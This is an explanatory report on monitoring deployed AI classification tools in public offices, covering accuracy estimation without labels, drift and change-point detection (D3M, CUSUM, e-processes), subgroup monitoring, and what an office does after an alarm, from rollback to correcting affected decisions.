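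The guarantee on true detections applies only if the highest disagreement on new cases exceeds the highest on old ones. D3M then detects the change with high probability, given enough new cases. The number it needs is roughly proportional to

1 ÷ (ξ − 2ε)²

where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement and ε is the tool's error rate on the old cases. If ξ is 30 points, a tool with an old error rate of 10% needs about four times as many cases as one with 5% (1/0.1² compared with 1/0.2²), other things being equal.

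If the models already disagreed as much on the old cases as on the new ones, D3M detects a harmful change about as rarely as it raises false alarms, no matter how many cases the office collects. This can happen when the tool was poorly trained, and is less likely with a more accurate tool.

### How well D3M worked

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three sets of public data in which models are known to do worse on the new cases. The heart disease model learned from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and then received patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The cancer model learned from lymph node slides at three hospitals and then received slides from another. The photograph model received newly collected pictures of the same ten kinds of object. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm, with the standard deviation over ten runs:

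| Cases in the batch | Heart disease | Lymph node slides | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% ± 19 | 89% ± 20 | 40% ± 10 |
| 20 | 25% ± 28 | 93% ± 5 | 45% ± 10 |
| 50 | 69% ± 33 | 99% ± 2 | 74% ± 12 |
| 100 | 93% ± 10 | 100% ± 0 | 91% ± 11 |
| 200 | 99% ± 1 | 100% ± 0 | 99% ± 1 |

With 200 cases, D3M detected nearly every change. With 50 heart patients, its results varied widely between runs that used the same data and method, which the researchers attribute to the random sampling. A simple classifier that learns to distinguish old cases from new ones raised an alarm 98% of the time on those 50 patients, but it detects any change in the cases, harmful or not.

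The published rates also make D3M look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the researchers discarded any run in which it raised false alarms on more than 10% of ordinary batches, and kept going until ten runs passed. An office could run the same check before using the monitor. Second, the researchers chose the settings that best detected the changes they were testing, which an office can't do for a fault that hasn't happened yet.

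Another test of D3M used hospital records from more than 200,000 patients and a model that predicts death within 14 days. When trained on older records, the model performed almost as well in later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms. When trained on adults aged 18 to 52, the model performed worse as it was given more patients over 85, and D3M detected the change, as did the other methods tested. The first result matters more to an office that already gets too many false alarms from drift tests.

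### One change in the data, two possible causes

Like drift tests, accuracy estimates can't distinguish a change in the people from a change in how they are recorded. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. If recorded listening drops, customers may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or the software may have failed to match customers to their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case the customers haven't changed.

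The researchers simulated both problems on real customer data and tested two estimators. Reweighting gives an old labelled case more weight if similar cases are now more common, much as an office can recalculate its error rate using the new shares of case types. It assumes that the customers have changed. Optimal transport matches old cases to new ones and keeps the old correct answers, so it assumes that only the way the data is recorded has changed.

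The table shows how far off each estimate of the F1 score was, on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 combines precision and recall into one number.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Software recorded zeros for half of them | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but otherwise it did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. A benefits office has the same problem choosing an assumption if more claims list a monthly income of zero, because the claimants may be poorer or the software may be converting blanks to zeros.

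Leest and colleagues therefore recommend checking the data pipeline to find what failed, then reproducing that fault on old labelled cases. The benefits office could take 1,000 reviewed claims, set the income to zero in the same share of them, run the tool again and count the errors. In their tests, the researchers generally got better estimates by treating the two causes separately, though they had simulated the faults and so knew what to look for.

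### A revised scheme that no estimate can detect

All these methods can fail at once if the rule for a correct answer changes. Suppose an examining group receives 1,000 applications a month, 100 of them for batch ice cream machines. Its tool gets 95% of the codes right for these machines and for everything else. In January, the maintainers of the classification scheme split the subgroup for these machines, and 60 of the 100 now belong under a new code. The applications look the same as in December, and nobody has updated the tool, so it still gives the old code.

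The tool is still right on 855 of the other 900 applications and on 38 of the 40 machines that keep the old code, so its accuracy has dropped to 89.3% (893 of 1,000).

| | Scheme unchanged | Scheme revised |
|---|---|---|
| Stability index for the applications | 0 | 0 |
| Average confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Share of outputs above the threshold | 95% | 95% |
| Highest disagreement in D3M | 18% | 18% |
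| Actual accuracy | 95% | 89.3% |

The failure doesn't come from any weakness in these particular methods:

1. The applications, outputs and confidence scores are the same whether or not the maintainers revise the scheme.
2. Any calculation that uses only this information must therefore give the same result in both situations.
3. The tool's accuracy differs between the two situations.
4. The result must therefore be wrong in at least one of them.

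More data or a better algorithm can't solve this. An estimate halfway between the two accuracies would be about 2.9 points off in both situations, and any other estimate would be further off in one of them. An alarm that goes off in 1% of ordinary months would also go off in only 1% of months after the revision.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without an assumption about the change or the tool, nobody can determine the accuracy on new cases unless the old labelled cases and the new inputs are together enough to determine the correct answers for those cases. They also show that it isn't enough to know that either the mix of inputs or the mix of correct answers has changed, because the same data can lead to two different error rates, depending on which one changed.

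Some concept changes can still be detected. Patent attorneys may start to write their claims differently after a revision, and a drift test could detect that. The office can also use information outside the inputs and outputs, such as the maintainers' published revisions or overrides by examiners who know about those revisions. Other changes come with less notice. Guan and colleagues give the example of updated clinical guidelines that lead to a different label for a patient with the same features. Similarly, a tribunal can gradually change how it interprets a benefit rule without announcing a date.

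### Testing the assumptions with a few reviews

Each method estimates accuracy without the correct answers by assuming that something has stayed the same. Reviewers can check that assumption on a small random sample of current cases.

| Method | What it assumes | What to check in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged confidence | Outputs with the same confidence are right as often as before | Average confidence against the share that are right |
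| Thresholded confidence | Wrong outputs above the threshold equal right outputs below it | The number of each |
| Corrected judge | The judge catches and wrongly rejects the same shares as before | The judge's verdicts against the reviewers' |
| Reweighted old cases | The error rate for each type of case is unchanged | The error rate for each type |
| D3M | The rule is unchanged, and harmful changes increase disagreement | The error rate in batches that raised no alarm |

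In the ice cream example, the average confidence is 95%, so 100 reviewed cases should contain about five errors. If that estimate is right, the chance of finding ten or more errors is about 3%, so the office could treat ten errors as good evidence that something is wrong. After the revision, the true error rate is 10.7%, and a sample of 100 has about a 64% chance of containing ten or more errors. The office would miss the change about one time in three, and would need a larger sample or another month's reviews.

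Checks can find many more errors if reviewers know which cases to check. After the split, 62 of the 100 ice cream machines have the wrong code. If reviewers check 20 of them against the revised scheme, they should find about 12 errors instead of the usual one.

A small sample is better at showing that an assumption is wrong than at confirming that it is right. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) describes how to calculate a range for the calibration error. If the whole range lies above zero, the office has good evidence that the scores are miscalibrated. If the range includes zero, the scores may be calibrated, or the sample may be too small to show that they aren't.

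Li and colleagues recommend a manual review when the estimated performance falls below an acceptable level, when different confidence measures give conflicting estimates, or when the mix of predicted classes differs from the old one. These triggers are sensible, but the revised classification scheme would not have set off any of them. The office therefore also has to review some randomly chosen cases even when every estimate looks normal.

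## Deciding when a change is large enough to raise an alarm

Suppose a tool normally gets 5% of its cases wrong, and reviewers check 100 randomly chosen cases each week. This week they found 8 errors. Even if the tool's error rate hasn't changed, they will find 8 or more errors about one week in eight, so an office that raised an alarm at 8 would have six or seven false alarms a year. If it waited for 12 errors, it would have a false alarm only about once in four and a half years. But if the tool's error rate doubled to 10%, reviewers would still find fewer than 12 errors in 70% of weeks, and the office would take more than three weeks on average to notice.

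Every alarm rule has to balance false alarms against delay in detecting a real change. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the two usual measures of this trade-off. They are the average run length, which is the average number of cases before a false alarm while the tool is sound, and the average detection delay. Raising the alarm threshold increases both.

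*KAISEN* (2026), a test of monitors for clinical risk models, compared alarm thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations over 48 runs. Higher thresholds gave fewer false alarms but longer delays, and in one group of patients the highest gave no false alarms. The paper warns against choosing a threshold because it gives no false alarms, since a model that has worsened keeps scoring patients until the alarm is raised. Average delays can also be misleadingly short, because they leave out faults the monitor never detects. The paper recommends no default threshold. An office has to decide how often it can investigate a false alarm, and set that number before monitoring starts.

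### Why a daily test keeps raising false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the office runs it once, on a sample whose size it chose in advance. An office that runs it every day for a year should expect about 18 false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes this as a trap for anyone who monitors a model continuously.

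False alarms are more common when software repeats the test after every case. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared an automated judge's recent scores with human scores and repeated the test whenever a new score arrived. In streams of 1,200 items where nothing changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams from one dataset and 67% from another. When Li introduced a fault, 16 of 60 alarms in the first dataset came before it started. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) also found that repeated tests of a model's accuracy raised false alarms far more often than the intended 5%.

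Monitoring more metrics produces more false alarms. If an office tests 50 metrics a day at the 1% level, it gets 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 false alarms a day, or one every two days on average. The average is the same if the metrics are related, but the false alarms then tend to come in clusters. False alarms also add up over repeated checks. Nguyen and colleagues set the false-alarm rate of their disagreement monitor, D3M, for each batch of cases. At their 10% setting, an office that checked one batch a day would get about three false alarms a month.

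The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 50 metrics, each test runs at 0.02% instead of 1%, and the office gets a false alarm about once in 100 days. But the corrected tests miss more faults. If a fault moves one metric by three standard deviations, the 1% test detects it on about 75% of days and the corrected test on about 29%.

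Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by simulating 30 days of monitoring with no drift. At the usual threshold of 0.2, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on almost none with 250 or more. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, raised very few false alarms at any number of daily cases, but it almost never detected the real shifts that Singh introduced later. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results list the same counts with and without it, so they don't show how much it helped.

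### Control charts

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to decide when a process needs attention. The office plots each week's error rate against limits that chance rarely exceeds, usually three standard deviations from the normal rate. For 100 reviews a week and a normal rate of 5%:

upper limit = 5% + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) = 5% + 3 × 2.18 = 11.5%

This is the 12-error rule from the start of the section. It judges each week alone, so it can miss a sustained increase. Suppose reviewers find 9, 11, 10, 9 and 11 errors in five consecutive weeks. No week crosses the limit, but the total is 50 errors when the office should expect 25.

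An exponentially weighted moving average combines each week's rate with the rates from earlier weeks. For example, the office can add 20% of this week's rate to 80% of last week's average. With the same five weeks, the average rises from 5% to 5.8%, then 6.8%, then 7.5%. Its three-standard-deviation limit is about 7.2%, because the average varies less than a single week's rate, so the alarm comes in week three. Guan and colleagues list both kinds of chart among the methods that healthcare has borrowed from manufacturing to monitor AI.

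### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, updates a score after every reviewed case. The office first chooses the fault it wants to detect, such as a rise from 5% to 10%. It then gives each result a weight that depends on how much likelier that result is at 10% than at 5%:

- weight of an error = ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693
- weight of a correct output = ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054
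- new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + weight)

One error raises the score from 0 to 0.693, and 13 correct outputs in a row bring it back to zero. At the normal error rate, 20 cases contain on average one error and 19 correct outputs, which lower the score by more than the error raises it, so the score stays near zero. At a 10% error rate, ten cases contain on average one error and nine correct outputs, and the score rises by about 0.207, or 0.0207 per case. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long run of correct outputs can't offset errors from a later fault.

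The office raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. A threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.21, keeps false alarms at least 10,000 reviewed cases apart on average. The expected delay is roughly

9.21 ÷ 0.0207 = 446 reviewed cases

For a rise to 20%, the weights become 1.386 and −0.172, the score gains 0.14 per case, and the delay falls to about 66 cases. An office that kept the weights for 10% would need about 97 cases to detect the same fault.

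At 20 reviews a day, reviewing 446 cases takes 22 working days. If the tool handles 2,000 cases a day, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% adds 100 wrong outputs a day, or about 2,200 before the alarm. A five-day review backlog extends the delay to 27 days and adds another 500 wrong outputs. These figures are averages, and an unlucky run of correct outputs could easily push the delay above 600 cases.

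The threshold of 9.21 is also much stricter than necessary. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes the easy way to derive a minimum run length, but the true run length can be far higher. In this example, false alarms would be more than 700,000 reviewed cases apart on average. A threshold of about 4.9 would reduce that average to the intended 10,000, and the office would then detect the rise after about 200 cases, or ten working days. The office can find such a threshold by simulating a sound tool thousands of times.

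The CUSUM detects a doubling after about 240 reviewed cases, compared with about 340 for the weekly chart, when its threshold is set to give the same false-alarm rate. It needs fewer cases because it uses the evidence from every week.

But a CUSUM depends heavily on the normal error rate the office enters. If the office estimated 5% from a few hundred reviews and the true rate was 7% all along, the lower threshold would produce a false alarm about every 900 cases instead of every 10,000. With these weights, the score also tends to rise only when the error rate exceeds about 7.2%, so the office might wait a very long time to detect a rise to 6.5%. It can run a second CUSUM for smaller changes, although that one will be slower to raise an alarm.

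### How fast an alarm can be

A better formula can't remove most of this delay. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved a lower bound that applies to every alarm rule. If A is the average number of cases between false alarms, p₀ the normal error rate and p₁ the rate after the fault, then

delay ≥ about ln(A) ÷ D, where D = p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

D is the average evidence each reviewed case provides about which of the two rates is true. It equals the average gain in the CUSUM score per case, which is 0.0207 in the main example. Delay here means the average delay in the worst case, when the results just before the fault happened to be good.

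Lorden's formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare, which is why a well-set CUSUM can take 200 cases when the formula gives 446. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay than the CUSUM, provided the office knows the error rates before and after the change and the cases are independent. If the error rate doubles from 5% and false alarms are 10,000 cases apart, the minimum worst-case average delay is therefore about 200 reviewed cases.

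The simple formula is still useful for comparing faults. The table uses A = 10,000, 20 reviews a day and a tool with 2,000 cases a day:

| Change in error rate | Reviewed cases | Working days | Extra wrong outputs before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 6% | 2,030 | 101 | 4,100 |
| 5% to 10% | 446 | 22 | 2,200 |
| 5% to 20% | 66 | 3.3 | 1,000 |
| 5% to 50% | 11 | 0.6 | 500 |

The smallest fault does the most damage before the alarm, because the delay grows faster than the number of daily errors shrinks.

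The number of cases an office reviews, not the speed of its computers, limits how close to "real time" it can detect errors. To detect a doubling of the error rate within one day, even the best rule needs about 200 reviews that day. At 20 minutes each, those reviews would occupy about nine reviewers full time.

Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay only a little, since the delay depends on the logarithm of A. By the simple formula, an office that allows ten times as many false alarms finds the fault ln(10) ÷ 0.0207, or 111, cases sooner. In the example, it would get a false alarm every 50 working days instead of every 500, and would find the fault five or six days sooner. If such a fault happens about once in two years, the office would carry out nine extra investigations in that time to avoid about 550 wrong outputs. That may be worthwhile for disability claims but not for search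 suggestions.

The bound also explains why some faults can trigger an alarm at once. If a sound tool never produces a certain result, such as a patent code that doesn't exist, then p₀ is zero, D is infinite, and a single occurrence is enough. One ordinary wrong answer isn't enough, because a sound tool produces those too.

### Tests that stay valid however often the office looks

A CUSUM will raise a false alarm if the office runs it long enough. Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising one, even if the office checks them after every case and stops whenever it likes.

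They work like a bet against the claim that the tool is sound. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and stakes all of it on each reviewed case. Using the same two error rates as before, the software multiplies the gambler's money by 0.10/0.05 = 2 after an error, and by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947 after a correct output. If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1

The game is fair, so the gambler can't expect to get richer. At 10%, the money tends to grow. Statisticians call this running total an e-process, and Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often luck can make it large. If Mₜ is the money after t cases, M₀ = 1 and the tool is sound, then

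P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

Someone who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100. An office that raises an alarm at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question, but with these tests, at least, checking frequently does not raise the 1% limit on false alarms.

The guarantee makes late faults harder to detect. While the tool is sound, the gambler slowly loses money, and after 1,000 cases the dollar has typically shrunk to less than a ten-millionth of its value. If a fault begins then, the gambler would need about 1,000 more reviewed cases to recover the loss and reach $100. The CUSUM avoids this delay by returning to zero, which is equivalent to giving the gambler a new dollar. Because of these resets, it lacks the lifetime guarantee.

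As a compromise, Farran's monitor divides the original dollar among many gamblers, each starting at a different case, and adds up their money. The gambler who starts at case t receives 1/(t × (t + 1)) of the dollar, so the shares add up to one and Ville's inequality still applies. But the gambler who starts at case 1,000 gets only about a millionth of a dollar. At a 5% false-alarm limit, that share has to grow 20-million-fold to trigger the alarm on its own, which takes about 810 cases in the main example.

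The gambler also has to bet on roughly the right fault. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a badly chosen alternative can leave the test unable to detect a real change. For example, if the weights are set for a rise from 5% to 20%, the gambler tends to lose money when the true rate is 8%. The paper's remedy is to spread the stake over several possible faults.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea. It gives a range for the error rate that, with a chosen probability, contains the true value at every moment. Zhang and colleagues used one in their monitor, which combines reviewed cases with an automated judge. The monitor raises an alarm when the lowest plausible value of the running error rate exceeds the highest plausible value of the original rate by more than a set tolerance. Unlike a simple CUSUM, this method allows for uncertainty about the original rate.

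A conformal martingale uses ranks, so it doesn't need error rates. As in conformal prediction, the software ranks the tool's error on each new case among its errors on earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. An imaginary gambler bets that the ranks will bunch together, for instance because new predictions are further off than old ones.

### What these tests achieved

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, compared conformal martingales with an anytime-valid test that tracks how often the correct answer falls outside the model's predicted range. They set both to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, changed the relationship between inputs and correct answers, and counted the cases until the alarm:

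| Data | Conformal martingale | Tracking the misses |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconducting materials | 173 | 803 |

The martingale was at least three times as fast as the other test. One reason may be that it uses the size of each error, while the other test records only whether the range missed. When the researchers replaced the lifetime guarantee with an average run length of 20,000 cases, the delays shortened by another 12% to 18%. Most offices could accept this weaker guarantee because they can tolerate an occasional false alarm.

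*WATCH* also adjusts the ranking when the mix of inputs changes mildly, so that a harmless change doesn't set off an alarm. But the researchers simulated the changes and knew the correct answer to every case immediately. An office that reviews 20 cases a day would need about six working days to collect 116 answers, plus the review lag.

Li tested an e-process on actual language models. For every five new items, the monitor had an automated judge re-score one item from a reused set of 200 that people had already scored. On unchanged streams, the e-process raised a false alarm 3% of the time, compared with 75% and 67% for the repeated significance test. Li then replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash to imitate an unannounced update. The e-process detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, usually after 500 to 550 new items. A method related to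 the CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated to keep false alarms low, detected it in only 8% and 40% of runs.

Older methods can outperform newer ones. Farran tested eight detectors on 10,000 simulated streams. Farran's own monitor raised false alarms in 3.8% of them and detected a sudden change after 77 cases on average. ADWIN, a detector from 2007 that adjusts the length of its comparison window, raised false alarms in 0.9% and detected the change after an average of 27 cases. ADWIN has no lifetime guarantee, and the test covered only 2,500 cases before the change, so its false alarms might accumulate over a longer period. Four of the other detectors raised false alarms in about 90% of streams or more, but Farran had left them all on their default settings.

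The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) ran related detectors on real streams of forecasts, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. Real cases often depend on each other. If a law firm files 40 applications with the same unusual layout, the tool may get many of them wrong for one reason, but a betting-based detector counts each error as separate evidence, and so does a CUSUM. The paper recommends publishing a monitor's alarm rate on clean data alongside any theoretical guarantee. An office can measure this rate by running the monitor on a past period that reviewers have already found to be normal.

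Mistakes in the theory can also go uncorrected for a while. Prinster and colleagues misstated a key theorem in the first four versions of their paper because they left out an assumption about how each case may depend on earlier ones. They corrected the theorem in the fifth version and report that their experiments are unaffected.

A monitor may correctly detect a change that the office doesn't care about. In a recession, for example, more borrowers default at every level of risk. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) presents an anytime-valid monitor for credit models that takes each month's number of defaults as given and tests only whether the defaults fell on the loans the model had rated as risky. A benefits agency could use a similar test for overpayment scores, but it would need another monitor for the overall level, because scores that are uniformly too low also mislead examiners.

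### Faults in a small group of cases

An overall error rate can hide a serious fault that affects a small group of applications. Suppose 2% of applications contain handwritten pages, and an update raises the tool's error rate on them from 5% to 50%. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.9%. By the simple formula, even a CUSUM tuned for exactly that rise needs about 11,400 reviewed cases to raise an alarm, which takes more than two years at 20 reviews per working day. A separate CUSUM for handwritten applications needs only 11 reviewed cases from that group.

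Collecting those 11 cases takes about 28 working days with a random sample of 20 cases a day, because a handwritten application appears in the sample only every two or three days. If reviewers deliberately check two handwritten applications a day, it takes about a week.

Separate monitors don't necessarily produce more false alarms. Suppose the office divides its cases into 50 groups of equal size and runs a CUSUM on each. If each CUSUM raises one false alarm per 10,000 cases in its group, it raises one per 500,000 cases in the whole office, so the 50 together still raise one per 10,000. The office has to adjust the threshold only if it uses the same case in several monitors. If it monitors 50 measures of every case, the threshold has to rise from ln(10,000), or 9.21, to ln(500,000), or 13.1. This makes the delay only about 42% longer, even with 50 times as many monitors.

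Li found that grouping can greatly affect whether a monitor detects a fault. In one experiment, the answers became less helpful on a single topic, but the scores from the cheap judge, which scored every answer, didn't reflect the change. A more expensive judge, which Li treated as correct, scored a sample. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the fault, even when the sample included 30% of the answers. With the same sample, a monitor with a separate test for each topic and type of score detected it in about 70% of runs.

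*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used a CUSUM to monitor the share of cancers that an AI found, and simulated drops in performance for some patient groups. It reports few false alarms and short delays in detecting the drops. But in live use, a hospital would need confirmed cancers to calculate that share, and a small group may have only a few a year.

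An office can monitor error rates only for the groups it has defined. If it groups applications by subject and a fault affects scans from one machine, every subject's error rate rises slightly, perhaps too little to trigger an alarm. The office should therefore group applications by technical categories, such as file format, server and tool version, as well as by subject or type of applicant.

### Slow decline against a moving baseline

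Some faults grow so gradually that the office gets used to them. If the error rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, it reaches 10.2% after a year. An office that compares each month with the previous one sees a rise of about 0.4 points, but with 400 reviews a month, chance alone can move that difference by three points, so the comparison may never raise an alarm.

A CUSUM that keeps 5% as its normal rate does better. Its score begins to climb steadily around week 22, when the error rate passes 7.2%. Even with the strict threshold of 9.21, it will usually raise an alarm by about week 38, when the rate is 8.8%. The CUSUM loses this advantage if the office updates the normal rate every month to match recent results.

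Some monitors update their baseline automatically. Farran's method adds each new case to the set it uses to judge later cases. After a change, the new kind of result therefore looks increasingly normal, and the evidence of a fault fades. The monitor has to detect the fault before then, which is harder after a long period without faults. In a test where the change affected part of the input space and then spread in stages, the method's average delay was 1,919 cases, compared with 115 for ADWIN. Farran suggests periodically resetting part of the monitor's memory.

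An average that goes back to the first day has a similar weakness, because a long record of good performance delays the detection of a new fault. Zhang and colleagues keep their baseline fixed but compare it with the tool's average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose that average has to rise from 5% to above 7% to count as a fault, and the true rate jumps to 10%. If the jump comes after 100 cases at 5%, the average crosses 7% within another 67 cases. If it comes after 1,000, crossing takes 667 cases, and the monitor then needs still more data to establish with confidence that the average is above 7%.

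A tool that is continually retrained still needs an alarm. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) notes that many methods for updating a model as new data arrive control only its average performance over long periods, so performance can still drop suddenly. The paper adapts a CUSUM to models that keep changing and to clinicians who change how they use them.

An office can compare error rates from recent weeks with each other, which helps to detect a sudden fault despite seasonal changes. To detect a slow decline, it can also compare the current rate with a fixed baseline from when it approved the tool. If an update lowers the error rate from 5% to 3%, the office should lower the baseline too, or the rate could return to 5% without triggering an alarm. The office should raise the baseline only after an audit, as with the reference window of a drift monitor.

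## What happens after an alarm, and who must act

An alarm is evidence that a tool's error rate has changed. It doesn't identify the cause or correct the cases that went through before it.

Suppose a patent office's classification tool handles 5,000 applications a week and gets 5% of them wrong. One Monday the vendor installs an update that passes only the first 80 pages of each application to the model. US applications put the claims after the description, so in the longest tenth of applications the model no longer sees the claims and has to guess the C* codes from the description. Its error rate on those applications rises from 5% to 55%, which doubles the overall rate:

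0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%

The office's nightly test set contains no long applications, so its score doesn't change. With 20 reviews a day, a well-tuned CUSUM raises the alarm after about ten working days.

### Confirming the alarm

The alarm may be due to a change in how cases are reviewed rather than in the tool. A new reviewer might be stricter, or someone might have revised the checklist. A blind second review of recent cases can help rule this out.

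Reviewers should also check some new, randomly chosen cases. An alarm goes off when recent results look bad, so those results probably exaggerate the problem. In 200 new cases, reviewers should find about 10 errors if the tool is sound and about 20 if its error rate has doubled. They would find 15 or more errors about one time in 13 with a sound tool and about nine times in ten with the faulty one.

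At 20 minutes each, those reviews take 67 hours. The office can warn examiners in the meantime, since a warning takes little effort to issue and is easy to withdraw. Some alarms, such as those triggered by a patent code that doesn't exist, need no confirmation.

### Finding the cause

| Possible cause | What to look for | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Blank, shortened or outdated inputs from a particular hour | Run the tool again on the complete originals |
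| Case mix | More cases of a difficult type, with the same error rate within each type | Recalculate the overall rate with the old shares |
| Rule change | Outputs that would have been right under the old rule | Mark the errors against both versions of the rule |
| New version | Errors that begin when the version field changes | Run the old and new versions on the same cases |

In the example, the version field shows that the errors began with the update. That doesn't prove the update caused them, because the maintainers might have revised the classification scheme the same week. Sorting the 200 fresh cases by length gives a much better clue, since about 11 of the 20 long applications have errors, compared with 9 of the other 180.

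Staff then run the old version on the same 20 long applications and mark its answers against the same scheme. It gets about one wrong. Only the version differs between the two runs, so neither the case mix nor the scheme can explain the gap. In the log of the model's input, the text stops before the claims. The fault is in the code that prepares the text, so restoring the old model without the old code would not fix it.

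### Warn, restrict, go back or switch off

The best response depends partly on how well people do the job without the tool. Suppose staff who classify applications by hand take 15 minutes per application and get 20% wrong, close to the error rates USPTO found in its contractors' work. Suppose also that examiners who receive a specific warning spend five minutes checking each long application and catch half the errors, while examiners who receive no warning catch none.

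| Response | Wrong codes left per week | Extra staff hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 500 | 0 |
| Warn examiners about long applications | about 363 | 42 |
| Classify long applications by hand | 325 | 125 |
| Return to the earlier version | 250 | Testing only |
| Switch the tool off | 1,000 | 1,250 |

Switching the tool off in this case would double the number of errors. Even with the fault, the tool does better than people on nine applications in ten.

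Returning to the earlier version is best if that version still works. It may lack codes that the maintainers have added since, or it may reopen a security hole that the update fixed. Staff should first test it on recent cases, including long ones. Until they finish, they can stop using the tool on long applications. A full shutdown is better when nobody can tell which cases the fault affects, or when the tool has become worse than the people who would replace it.

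To be useful, a warning has to be specific enough for an examiner to act on, such as "Check the claims in applications over 80 pages" rather than "The tool may be less reliable than usual."

### Who does the work by hand

Classifying the long applications by hand takes 125 hours a week. If the office has ten people who know how to do it, and each can spare eight hours a week, it has only 80 hours. The 45-hour shortfall adds 180 unclassified applications to the backlog each week. If the repair takes two weeks, the backlog reaches 360, and the office needs just over another week to clear it.

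With no spare time, all 500 would wait each week, and the backlog would remain after the repair. A full shutdown would need about 31 people working full time. An office that cut its classification staff when it introduced the tool can't supply them, so its managers will be under pressure to keep a faulty tool running.

The staff also need to stay in practice. Having them classify a random share of cases before they see the tool's answer is a way to measure errors, and it also helps them maintain their skill.

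### Who may stop the tool

The office should decide what error rate will make it act before it sees one. USPTO's unfilled "X%" shows how easily a threshold can stay undefined, and the practitioners at NIST's workshops asked for agreed thresholds too. A simple one compares the harm from errors with the cost of doing the work by hand:

stop using the tool when its error rate > manual error rate + (manual time per case ÷ time lost per error)

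If each error takes up two hours, the threshold is 20% + 15/120, or 32.5%. Long applications, at 55%, are well above it, and the rest are well below. The formula counts only time, so a benefits office would have to add the harm to a claimant who goes without money, which could change its threshold a lot.

Somebody also needs permission to act when the threshold is crossed. If stopping the tool requires a committee that meets monthly, an error that takes ten days to detect can easily go 40 days before anyone responds. It is safer to let one named person on duty restrict the tool at once, and to require evidence and a second person's approval to restart it. The second person's performance targets shouldn't depend on keeping the tool in use.

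When the fault is large, the office can quickly gather the evidence it needs to restart the tool. On ten long applications, the tool should make no more than one or two errors if the repair worked, and five or six if it didn't. The office should then add some long applications to the nightly test set.

### Correcting earlier decisions

By the time of the alarm, the tool has classified 10,000 applications since the update, and about 1,000 of them are wrong. Checking them all by hand would take 2,500 hours. The office can use the version field and the log of input text to narrow the list to the 1,000 long applications, which would take 250 hours to check. About 550 of those have wrong codes. The list grows by 100 long applications each day until the office restricts the tool.

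The office can halve the work again by running the old version on the complete files and checking only the cases where the two versions disagree. If the old version's 50 errors are among the faulty version's 550, the versions will disagree on 500 cases, which will take 125 hours to check. The office would miss the 50 errors that both versions make, but those would have occurred without the update too.

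The records also show how far each error has spread. If an examiner has already overridden the code, the office can skip that case. If no one has started work on the application, the office only needs to assign a new code and perhaps a new examiner. If someone has, the office should also repeat any automated search that used the wrong code. Few of these applications will have reached a final decision after two weeks, whereas a benefits office could well have refused claims or sent out payments by then and would have to reopen those cases.

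The office shouldn't wait for people to appeal, since a claimant may not know that software affected the decision. It should also keep uncorrected outputs out of the data it uses to retrain the tool or set baselines, or the fault will start to look normal.

All this depends on records that an agency may be free to delete. In August 2026, the US National Archives issued guidance that using AI does not automatically create federal records (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). The guidance describes when agencies should preserve AI-related material but sets no single rule, so an office may have to set its own retention period.

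### What the vendor sees and what the office sees

The vendor of a purchased tool knows when it changed the software, and it may hear about the same fault from other customers. It can also examine the model, which the office usually can't. But the vendor rarely learns which outputs were right, because the office has the reviewed cases and the final decisions. In the example, the vendor could see that its update shortened the text, but only the office could see that the codes were wrong.

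A contract can require the vendor to share what the office will need:

| Contract term | What the office can do with it |
|---|---|
| Notice before each change, with a description | Compare the date of the change with the start of the errors |
| A fixed version, with the previous one kept available for a set time | Test both versions on the same cases, and go back if necessary |
| Logs of inputs, outputs and versions that the office can export | List the cases that the fault affected |
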